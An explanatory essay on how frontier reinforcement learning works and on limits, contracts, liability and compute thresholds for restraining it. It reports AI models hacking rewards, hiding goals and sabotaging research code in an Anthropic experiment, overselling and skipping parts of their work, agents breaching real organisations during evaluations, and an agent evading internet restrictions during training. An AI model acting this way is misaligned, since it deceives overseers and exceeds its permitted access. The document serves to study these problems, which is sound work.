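# Restraining frontier reinforcement learning: limits, contracts, liability and norms against a race to the bottom

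## How frontier reinforcement learning works and why laboratories scale it

In reinforcement learning (RL), an AI model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies that build large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first used RL mainly to make their models helpful and polite. Since late 2024 they have used much more of it to make the models better at mathematics, programming and, increasingly, office work.

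A few companies, known as "frontier laboratories", have the most capable AI models. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In China, Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot AI and Z.ai train competing models. Some researchers blame heavy reinforcement learning for models that break rules to raise their scores. The security incidents and training pauses of 2026 made the question of restraining such training more urgent.

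### One coding task, from start to finish

Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has published more than most developers about its training. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one type of task it uses, in which an AI agent receives a working codebase with a large set of tests and deletes one feature, leaving the rest functional. The training task is to write the feature again. Suppose the deleted feature is a function that converts a date typed by a user ("3 May 26") into a standard format.

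The model starts with a short instruction and an isolated copy of the codebase. It can read, edit and search files and run commands. These tools, the task and the scoring rule make up the environment. The model looks for the places that call the missing function, writes a version of it, runs it, edits it again and stops. That whole attempt is one rollout. The model makes many rollouts of the same task, and they differ because its choices are partly random. The grader, here a program, then runs the tests on each finished codebase. In the simplest scheme, a rollout scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

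Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) sets out the loop: sample a problem, run a group of rollouts, then update the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) according to how good the solutions were. The learning comes from comparison within the group. For G rollouts with scores r₁ to r_G, a common rule gives each rollout an "advantage":

A_i = r_i − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G

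A rollout's advantage is its score minus the group average. The update makes the words and commands in a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If 2 of 64 rollouts pass, the average is about 0.03, so each success has an advantage of 0.97 and each failure −0.03. A rare success therefore changes the model a lot. If all 64 pass or all 64 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

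Developers therefore watch the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at laboratories and environment-building start-ups for Epoch AI's newsletter. Several said a useful task needs a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Once the pass rate reaches around 70%, a developer might discard the task and move on to harder ones, so tasks stop being useful as a model improves. Cursor never trains on the same prompt twice, and it trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2.

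In practice, scoring involves more than a 1 or 0. Cursor also rewards concise code and good style, and penalises rollouts that take too long. Developers can also change the scoring during a run. Cursor watches for odd behaviour during training and occasionally adds a reward to correct it, as it did when the model began leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments.

### How RL differs from pretraining

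RL starts from a model that has already learned a great deal in pretraining. There, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next one. The text supplies the right answer, so every token gives some feedback. Cursor reports that an RL rollout can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A pass/fail grade on the whole rollout carries at most one bit of information, and it does not show which of the model's many decisions helped. Cursor has partly solved this problem by inserting a hint at the point where a rollout went wrong and training the model towards the behaviour that the hint produces.

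Pretraining rewards a model for producing what a human writer produced, while RL rewards the result, however the model reached it. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an opinion post written about three months after OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, argues that this difference makes RL worse for safety. The post holds that imitation puts little pressure on a model to plan ahead or to exceed human ability, while scoring final results pushes it towards both. Commenters contested the conclusion, some of them arguing that a model that reasons in readable text is easier to oversee.

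Pretraining still matters when developers scale up RL. Cursor gave copies of a smaller open model small, medium and large amounts of extra pretraining on code, then put each copy through an identical RL run. The better a copy predicted code before RL, the higher its reward afterwards. A developer under a limit on RL alone could therefore do more pretraining to get better results from the RL it was still allowed.

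### Reward hacking

If the tests for the date function check four dates, the model could write a proper parser, or it could write a program that recognises those four inputs and returns the expected answers. Either program would pass the tests and earn the rollout a score of 1, but the second would fail on any other date. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task's author intended. Because the update depends only on the score, it strengthens the trick as much as it would have strengthened the parser.

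Cursor's own cases are about as harmless but more inventive. In one, a Python type-checking tool's cache still held traces of the deleted feature, and the model worked out the cache's format and recovered the missing function's signature. In another, the model decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor found both cases with automated monitoring.

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. One described models that look up a published solution, or inspect later versions of the codebase in which a human has already fixed the bug. Another said that a sound grader takes "many many iterations" of checking. Barber and Denain add that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, but that the problem remained just as high a priority for everyone.

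### Why RL became a main route to better models

Until 2024, the usual way to get a better model was to pretrain a bigger one on more text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that pretraining grew by a factor of about a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. GPT-4.5 added another factor of ten, but OpenAI then retired it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) collects reports from that period that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had found their latest large pretraining runs disappointing. Some prominent researchers blamed a shortage of good text, though Caputo notes that others disagreed. At most, a shortage was approaching, since one estimate put the world's stock at 300 trillion tokens and leading models used about 15 trillion.

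OpenAI found another route with o1, which it trained by RL on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, concludes that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and still got a model that was better at coding and search, because it put more effort into post-training, the stages after pretraining. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, attributed the major capability gains of the previous months to increases in RL compute.

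ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* goes further and credits the whole improvement between releases of one generation, such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, to post-training, reasoning that both share a base model. That may well be right, but post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies good examples, and the newsletter's evidence on whether RL or fine-tuning contributes more is mixed. Mistral Large 4 got most of its gains from RL, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seems to have gained more from fine-tuning.

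Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has made a serious argument that RL is a poor investment from here on. He read the slopes off OpenAI's published charts for o1 and found that a developer would need about 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from letting the model use 100 times more compute when answering. Early gains took little compute because RL started from almost nothing, and on this view further gains will take far more. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data are thin, because the charts have only a few points and no numbers on their compute axes, and that RL methods have probably improved a good deal since. It also points out that RL lets a model do some tasks that it could not do before with any amount of thinking time. Cursor saw something similar in Composer 2, where RL raised both the average score and the best score over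 several attempts, although Cursor was measuring its own product. If Ord is right, laboratories will lose less by accepting a limit than they fear, but their spending suggests that they don't believe his argument.

### How much compute and money RL takes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the amount of compute they used for RL on their leading models, its share of total compute, or a list of the environments they used, so outsiders have to rely on partial information.

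Cursor has published the clearest figures on how much compute goes into RL. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) reports that the model received 20 times more RL than its predecessor, starting from the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model had. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says on its product page that 85% of the compute went into "additional training and RL", which includes further pretraining on code. But Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model that Moonshot AI had already pretrained, and built a model specialised for coding. A laboratory that pretrains its own general model would probably use a smaller share of its compute this way.

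The industry as a whole is shifting toward RL, but there is no figure for how far. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis judged that laboratories' spending on RL was generally small next to pretraining. In February 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reported that Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, was mostly working on RL. This is a supplier's account of its own business, and it measures work rather than computation.

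Theoretical work hasn't settled what share of training compute will eventually go to RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) extrapolates from curves fitted to training results and finds that RL should get a larger share as the total budget grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that pretraining keeps the largest share throughout, and that the best share for RL first rises with the budget and then falls. Both papers describe an ideal split under simplifying assumptions and don't measure how laboratories actually divide their compute.

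RL's share of training also depends on whether it is measured in operations or money. Developers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), but a chip performs fewer of these per hour in RL because so much of RL consists of generating rollouts. Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that pretraining runs at 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed and RL at 5 to 20%. At the midpoints, an operation costs twice as much in RL, so if RL accounts for half of a model's training FLOP, it accounts for two thirds of the training cost. RL compute goes to generating rollouts, updating the weights and running the grader. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) asks researchers to report how much goes to each alongside the total, since two runs with the same total can divide it very differently.

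Environments cost much less than chips. Barber and Denain give $200 to $2,000 as the usual price of a task, about $20,000 for a simple replica of a website and around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. They cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. By comparison, OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026 was about $19 billion. The $1 billion figure is itself uncertain. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's market analysis, estimates that Anthropic pays suppliers of coding and computer-use environments something like tens of millions of dollars a year. The gap may be partly because the $1 billion was a plan under discussion, while Wing VC's estimate covers only part of the market. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors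 to Chinese AI Lab Training* relayed an estimate by Forbes that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, but that figure covers all their data work and doesn't list environments separately.

The sellers may not be able to supply the missing information either. When Barber and Denain asked one founder whether customers used the environments for RL or only to produce fine-tuning examples, the founder said this was "pretty hard to answer".

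### Competition, and what could bind a developer

If a laboratory spends two extra months checking its graders before a large run, its model comes out two months later. Nobody loses much if its rivals do the same, but otherwise the laboratory may lose customers to them, and its managers know this when they decide. A race to the bottom is competition in which each developer cuts safeguards because it expects its rivals to do so. Commercial pressure does affect training decisions. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's smaller training run partly to market time pressure on OpenAI. This is evidence that OpenAI was in a hurry, but not that it cut safeguards.

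Good intentions inside one company are a weak answer to this kind of pressure, so most proposals rely on an external incentive, meaning a reward or penalty that comes from outside the developer's own judgement. There are four main ways to create one:

- By contract, a developer promises a customer, investor, supplier or another laboratory that it will keep to a limit, and the other side can enforce the promise.
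- Liability makes the developer pay for harm that its model causes, which gives it a reason to spend money on prevention.
- A professional norm works through the opinion of peers, including the engineers whom a laboratory needs to hire and keep.
- A law binds every developer within its reach, including those that would never have agreed to it.

Limits, contracts, liability and norms can each slow RL down, for example by capping the compute in a run or delaying the next one. They can also change how a developer does RL, including which environments it trains on, how hard it tests the graders and who watches the rollouts. Changing the method looks cheaper than slowing down. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that a laboratory spends around $2,400 on compute for each task during training. On that figure, doubling the spending on a $1,000 task to get a better grader would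 add less than a third to the combined cost of the task and its compute. The delay probably matters more than the money. People who build environments say their bottleneck is quality control, which is slow, so a laboratory that insists on more of it gives its rivals time.

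## Whether more reinforcement learning makes models less safe

A limit on RL is worthwhile only if RL causes the harm. That is hard to establish, because the models trained with the most RL are also the most capable, and outsiders have not inspected the environments laboratories trained them in. If models cheat because of the amount of RL, a cap on compute should reduce the cheating. If they cheat because the graders are flawed, a cap leaves those graders in place and only gives the model less practice at exploiting them.

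### The case for less RL

*We need to RL less*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, argues that training models on tasks they nearly always fail makes them less safe. The author reasons that a model succeeds at such a task only if everything it does serves the score. Other traits it learned in training, such as candour with the user or respect for the bounds of the assignment, get in the way, so RL weakens them. The author would train on tasks that the model passes in about four tries. The author also suggests giving the largest model very little RL and using it for conversation and planning, while smaller, heavily trained models do the programming.

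The post contains no experiment. Its evidence is the security incidents of July 2026, some odd outputs that users had shared online, and a comparison of the older model Claude 3 Opus to a child who finds school so easy that he never learns to strain over grades. Its main proposal is easier RL, which differs from the proposal in its title. One commenter illustrated the difference with made-up numbers. If a hard task adds ten times as much capability as an easy one but a hundred times as much misalignment, a laboratory could train on ten times as many easy tasks and reach the same capability with a tenth of the misalignment. A cap on the amount of RL would forbid that safer run.

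Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who mostly studies AI designed along the lines of the human brain, argues more generally in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* that an algorithm that chooses actions to maximise a score will find ways of raising it that the programmer never intended. He adds that nobody knows how to write a score whose ruthless pursuit would end well. One of his examples is a program that won at tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board by playing moves so far away that the opposing program crashed. He mostly exempts today's language models, because they get most of their behaviour from imitating human text.

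*LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, also by Byrnes, explains why he expects the exemption to wear off. Imitation gives a model some human decency along with human failings, and each further dose of RL dilutes it. He thinks the dose so far has been small, and illustrates this with an invented case. Pretraining lifts the chance of solving some task from practically nothing to 0.1%, and RL lifts it from there to 90%. If each doubling of the chance counts as one bit, RL contributed

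log₂(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 10 bits,

while pretraining contributed 322. If so little RL already produces visible cheating, Byrnes reasons, much more of it is a bad prospect.

A commenter objected that a model's goals may take very little information to specify, so ten bits in the wrong place could change all of them, and that nobody can bound how fast the model's decency would erode. Byrnes called this a reasonable view. He also says that it is unclear how fast RL dilutes that decency, and that some training methods reduce the damage. He therefore predicts that more RL makes models less safe but not by how much, so his argument is hard to use for setting a numerical limit. He doesn't claim that a model without RL would be safe either. By his account, Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, had no RL and was badly misaligned, though in a more human way.

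In *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn asks why reward hacking persists when everyone in the field knows that leaky environments teach it and laboratories keep repairing them. One of 1a3orn's guesses is that training environments don't consistently reward giving up. A human engineer who is stuck can tell the manager, but a model in training can do this only if the environment contains a simulated user and the grader rewards an honest admission of failure. Some environments probably have no such user. Others may reward giving up only when the obstacle shows early, for example when the file to edit doesn't exist, and a model trained on those could learn that admitting failure after long work is never rewarded. Environments also come from many suppliers, who may disagree about when a model should ask a question or refuse, so the policy rewarded in every environment is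 to keep going. 1a3orn acknowledges having no direct evidence that the simulated users are this inconsistent.

The other guess is that training on nearly impossible tasks reinforces something like desperation. *We need to RL less* quotes this part at length to support its case. But 1a3orn thinks the environments are probably to blame, and that ordinary investigation of them would show how.

### What the experiments found

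Anthropic ran the most direct experiment, reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers taught a pretrained model about several ways to cheat on coding tests, either through extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by RL on coding environments from Anthropic's real training that they knew were open to those cheats. As they expected, the model learned to cheat. When cheating took hold, the model also did sharply worse on tests for other kinds of misconduct, although nothing in the training rewarded these. Asked about its goals, it reasoned about how to hide them in about half of its answers. When it worked on the code of the research project itself, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in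 chat, but the misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent.

The researchers then repeated the training but changed the instruction to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on more than 99% of tasks, yet the other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. They call this method inoculation prompting. They argue that cheating against instructions also teaches a model to be the sort of character that breaks rules, and that giving it permission to cheat avoids this.

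This is strong evidence against blaming the amount of RL alone. The runs used similar amounts of RL on the same environments and ended with similar rates of cheating, and one sentence in the prompt accounted for most of the difference in the models' other behavior. Stopping the model from cheating also prevented the wider misconduct. The experiment gives little evidence of how often such misconduct arises in normal training, since the researchers picked environments with loopholes and told the model about them. Inoculation also doesn't stop the cheating itself, and Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that this method and others like it haven't stopped released models from cheating and overselling their work.

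Other studies also suggest that safety depends on what the grader rewards. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used RL to train language models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a study in which RL-trained models exploited loopholes in their environments. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI accept that RL can introduce misalignment. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, they test whether using RL to reward beneficial behaviour can spread it to new situations.

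The desperation argument rests on a study of a model's internal activity, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters who felt that emotion. They averaged the model's internal activity on each set of stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result was a "vector" for each emotion, which they could measure as the model processed other text or add to its internal activity as it ran. In one test, the model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. The researchers report that such vectors also affect how often the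 model hacks its rewards, flatters users or resorts to blackmail. They stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

According to 1a3orn, the same work found that the desperation vector becomes more active when a model repeatedly fails the tests of a seemingly impossible task, and that this makes hacking more likely. 1a3orn infers that desperation is active through much of RL, since laboratories choose tasks that models mostly fail. That is plausible, but Sofroniew and colleagues trace these emotion concepts to the human writing used in pretraining, and evidence that desperation leads to hacking in a finished model doesn't show that RL strengthened it. The label "desperation" may also mislead, since *When emotion descriptors fail* argues that some of these patterns serve purposes with no clear human counterpart, such as reward hacking.

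1a3orn argues that desperation could matter even if the grader never rewards a hack, citing the experiment *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. Its researchers collected a model's solutions to Python problems under an instruction that permitted special tricks for faulty tests. They removed every solution that used such a trick, checked much of the remainder by hand, and trained a model on it without the instruction. That model still hacked far more often than the original model. Apparently the reasoning in the clean solutions leaned towards tricks that the solutions did not use, and the model learned this tendency. If this carries over to RL, a perfect grader would not be quite enough to prevent hacking. It may carry over only weakly, because the researchers used a fixed set of solutions and had invited the tricks.

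Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, measured how often a model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of answers with such a mention rose from 2% to 20.6% during one RL run. This awareness makes safety tests less trustworthy, though it isn't itself misconduct, because the study also found that models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested. The rise is weaker evidence about the effect of more RL than it looks, since a model also becomes more capable during a run, and a more capable model may recognise a test because it understands its situation better.

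### The incidents of July to September 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely culprits on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

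*We need to RL less* treats this as blatant reward hacking, with the agents trying to steal the answers. According to METR, though, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. That motive fits the "RL less" argument at least as well, because RL strengthens whatever behavior satisfies a scorer. It also fits 1a3orn's account, since a model that has encountered many graders with unstated requirements would have learned that inspecting each new one helps.

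At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). According to *We need to RL less*, one of the models had identified its target as real. Reuters later reported a fourth hacking incident at Anthropic (*OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, September 2026). Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed United States government websites over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*).

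Nobody outside the laboratories can relate these events to an amount of RL, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how much they used. Every model involved probably had a lot, so there is no lightly trained group for comparison. The number of evaluations also matters, since three breaches in a thousand runs would mean something very different from three in ten million. In a cybersecurity evaluation, the model is told to attack systems, so a mistake in the setup can lead it to attack a real company while following its instructions.

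Faulty containment explains how the agents reached outside targets, but not why they tried. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested this behaviour entirely in simulation. It gave models a task and recorded whether they attacked simulated targets outside it, which nobody had asked them to do. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. No sandbox failed in these tests, so the behaviour came from the model.

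Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so the gap between the two models doesn't establish that more RL makes a model more willing to attack. Sol might have tried as often as Astra and failed more. The share of runs in which each model attempted an attack would be better evidence about its inclinations.

A September incident at OpenAI bears more directly on RL because it happened during training. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reported that an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused much of its other work on its most capable models. If the chatbot's answer had helped the rollout pass, the next update would have made the same evasion more likely. The containment failure was therefore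 also a fault in the training environment, and the longer such a run continues, the more often it can reward the evasion.

### Better graders, readable reasoning and lost capability

If bad environments cause the misconduct, a laboratory could fix them and keep using RL. The environments could probably be much better. 1a3orn points to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Experts reviewed the problems before release, but Epoch AI still found errors in about a third of the official solutions. Epoch AI's corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), dealt with errors in 42% of all the problems. OpenAI audited tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, and found that 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for features that the task description never mentioned. Both sets are for testing models, and their makers probably took more care than most suppliers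 of training tasks do. When a training task has a wrong answer key, a model can pass only by getting round the grader.

Redwood Research offers the most detailed account of misconduct that better grading might cure. Its author worked mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult jobs and found that they oversold their work, skipped the trickier parts and stopped early. When asked to reproduce a published paper, Opus 4.5 often left out substantial pieces without mentioning it, though it typically admitted this when the author asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions. The problems were worst on work that a program can't easily check, as one would expect if graders had rewarded work for looking successful. The author puts a 70% chance on this behaviour becoming much rarer within a year and 45% on it virtually disappearing, but expects it to persist on work so hard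 to judge that human experts often disagree. The author is also unsure how much would remain if laboratories perfected the incentives in their existing environments. Better grading therefore seems a good remedy for most programming, but it is doubtful whether it would work for research, strategy and advice.

Another reply is that RL may make a model easier to oversee. Commenters on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* made this case when reasoning models were new. One accepted that applying RL to a given model makes it riskier, but argued that the comparison should be between equally capable models. He preferred a weaker text predictor that RL has taught to reason at length in writing to a stronger one that does more of its reasoning internally, because people can read the written reasoning. The post's author answered that capability should not be held equal, since the first priority is to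 keep it below a dangerous level. The author's point would hold if laboratories responded to a limit on RL by accepting weaker models, but if they made up the lost capability with more pretraining, the result could be the opaque kind of model that the commenter feared.

The 20.6% figure for evaluation awareness came from reading a model's reasoning, but more RL may make models' reasoning less readable. Byrnes notes that graders generally ignore the reasoning and score the result, so RL does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. People can still follow it, which he takes as a sign that RL has not yet changed models very much. A commenter on his post adds that pretraining is cheapest with designs that process a whole text at once, and that these designs happen to push long reasoning into written words. The commenter argues that laboratories have less reason to keep these designs as RL takes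 a larger share of the budget.

Less RL would also reduce capability, and the persistence that makes models dangerous is part of what customers pay for. One reader of *We need to RL less* had asked Anthropic's Fable how a feature of a video game worked, which no human on the internet seemed to know. The model found the game's code, got around a download limit, read the code and answered the question. The reader thought this was marvellous and wished the author luck in persuading people to give it up. The author could only hope that a less devious model would be useful enough to make up for the loss. That hope has some basis. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a post from 2025, observes that hacking makes models less usable and slows further RL, so laboratories have a commercial reason to reduce it. But they have less reason to fix hacking that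 customers don't notice.

### Separating amount, difficulty and environment quality

The same 2025 post found that nearly all its examples of reward hacking came from models with extensive RL. It also gave another possible explanation, that earlier models weren't capable of most of these hacks. To test whether RL was the cause, the post proposed comparing reasoning models with the models they were trained from, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3, and plotting the rate of hacking against the amount of RL. That would be a good start, but even if hacking increased with RL, the plot wouldn't show whether easier tasks or better graders would have prevented the increase.

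These causes probably also multiply one another. Suppose that 1% of rollouts try a cheat that always fools the grader, and the others try honestly. If honest attempts pass 1.5% of the time, cheats make up

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.015) ≈ 40%

of all the successes that RL reinforces. If honest attempts pass 25% of the time, the cheats' share is about 4%. If the developer closes the loophole, it is zero in both cases. On this simple model, difficulty makes a leaky grader do far more damage, and the amount of RL sets how often the damage repeats. A cap on the amount would then help somewhat, but a repaired grader would help more.

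A laboratory could test this with four training runs from the same pretrained model. Two runs would use hard tasks, and two would use the same tasks with a hint in the prompt to make them easier. In each pair, one run would use carefully audited environments, and the other would use the same environments with a few known loopholes reopened. The researchers would save copies of the model during each run to measure the effect of the amount of training. They would test each copy on new tasks that allow cheating, including some it could solve honestly and some it couldn't.

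If the amount of reinforcement learning is the main cause, cheating should rise in all four runs, even the one with easy tasks and sound graders. If task difficulty is the main cause, cheating should rise in both hard runs. If environment quality is the main cause, cheating should rise only in the runs with loopholes, and by the arithmetic above it should rise much faster in the hard one. Given the perfect-labels experiment, cheating might also rise somewhat in the hard run with sound graders, which would support the desperation argument. The researchers would need to compare copies of equal capability, to rule out that stronger models simply cheat more successfully. They would also need to record how far each model had moved from its starting point, because the same number of rollouts changes a model by different amounts on easy and hard tasks.

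Outsiders can run small versions on open models, but the results may not hold at the scale that matters, and few outsiders can afford RL at that scale. As a cheaper option, 1a3orn proposes giving four to ten people an unbiased sample of 10 or 20% of the environments behind a misbehaving model, and a month or two to read the scoring code and the model's transcripts. 1a3orn expects they would probably find the cause. Such an audit would show how many of the tasks reward cheating, though not what less RL would have done. The laboratory could allow it without stopping any training.

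## Choosing what to limit and how to measure it

No laboratory has published an experiment like that, so anyone drafting a restraint now must choose what to limit without knowing which feature of RL does the most harm. The candidates are the total compute spent on RL, the difficulty and length of the tasks, the tools they allow, which models are trained heavily, and the quality of the environments. A good limit uses a number that the developer can calculate and others can check. It should also be hard to satisfy on paper while training continues as before, and most of the candidates do badly on this second requirement.

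### Counting the compute in a run

Total compute is the easiest limit to write down. Suppose a developer runs RL on a model with N = 2×10¹¹ active parameters, meaning the weights that the model uses for any one token, and the model generates D = 10¹³ tokens of rollouts. For each token it generates, the chips do about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so generation costs

2ND = 2 × (2×10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 4×10²⁴ FLOP.

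To learn from a token, the chips process it again and then work backwards through the model to find how each weight should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much work as the forward pass, so training on every token costs

6ND = 6 × (2×10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP,

and the whole run costs 1.6×10²⁵.

Now suppose the developer scores every rollout but discards half of them before the update. Generation still takes 4×10²⁴ FLOP, training falls to 6×10²⁴, and the total is 10²⁵. The model may be no worse, because a rollout that scores close to its group's average hardly changes the weights. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) compares 80 methods of making RL more efficient. One trains only on selected rollouts and matches or improves the quality of the result. Another predicts which tasks the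 model won't learn from and skips them, cutting the number of rollouts by a factor of 3.35 with no loss of quality. A developer under a compute cap could adopt these methods and give its model as much effective RL as before.

The total also depends on what the developer counts. These are the possible answers for the same run, in FLOP:

| What the developer counts | Trains on every rollout | Discards half |
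|---|---|---|
| Weight updates only | 1.2×10²⁵ | 6×10²⁴ |
| Updates, and generation of the rollouts it trained on | 1.6×10²⁵ | 8×10²⁴ |
| Updates, and generation of all rollouts | 1.6×10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |

A contract that mentioned only "training compute" would let the developer choose which row of the table to apply. The table leaves out the compute used by the grader, which may be a large model, and by attention, which relates each new token to all the earlier ones. Attention compute can become substantial in rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

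A developer could instead calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. At 12.5% of peak, the midpoint of Epoch AI's assumption for RL, 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take about 75 days to complete the example run. But the developer supplies that share, and if it claimed 8%, its reported total would fall by more than a third. A cap on chip-hours would avoid disputes over the share, but it would have to be lowered whenever faster chips arrived.

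A cap on reinforcement learning compute limits how often a faulty environment can reward cheating and how much capability a developer can gain just by using more compute. But the developer can move the compute it saves into pretraining or supervised fine-tuning.

### What the legal thresholds count

Two laws already use training compute to decide which models they cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" and requires its provider to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither law stops a developer from crossing its threshold, so they are more useful here as definitions than as limits.

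By itself, the example run is over the European threshold and at 16% of the Californian one. If the developer discards half the rollouts, it lands exactly on 10²⁵, which isn't *more* than 10²⁵. In practice this trick would achieve little, because both laws count the model's other training too. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens, the amount Caputo gives for leading models, takes

6 × (2×10¹¹) × (1.5×10¹³) = 1.8×10²⁵ FLOP.

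The model would therefore cross the European threshold before RL began. Under California's law, pretraining and RL would together count as 3.4×10²⁵, and the developer could do about five times as much RL before the law applied.

In Europe, rollouts fairly clearly count. Under an annex to the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers should generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The annex doesn't mention RL, but its rule for private synthetic data fits rollouts closely. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. On that reading, the bottom row of the table is the right one. Caputo worried in early 2025 that the threshold would miss reasoning models unless regulators stretched the Act's phrase about cumulative compute "quite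 far", which the Commission's guidelines did that July.

The annex also has exclusions that a drafter shouldn't copy without thought. Providers may leave out evaluations, the training of reward models (models used as graders), and failed experiments in generating synthetic data. A developer could try to describe a batch of discarded rollouts as a failed experiment. The exclusion for distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, matters more. A developer could give one model a great deal of RL, have it write out solutions, and train a second model to copy them. The second model's total would omit all the compute used to train the first. The estimate also has to be accurate only to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement, so a provider could report 9.7×10²⁴ FLOP for a run that took 1.25×10²⁵.

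Another gap concerns companies that do RL on another company's model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 1.8×10²⁵ FLOP to train, the company could use up to 6×10²⁴ FLOP on RL without becoming a provider.

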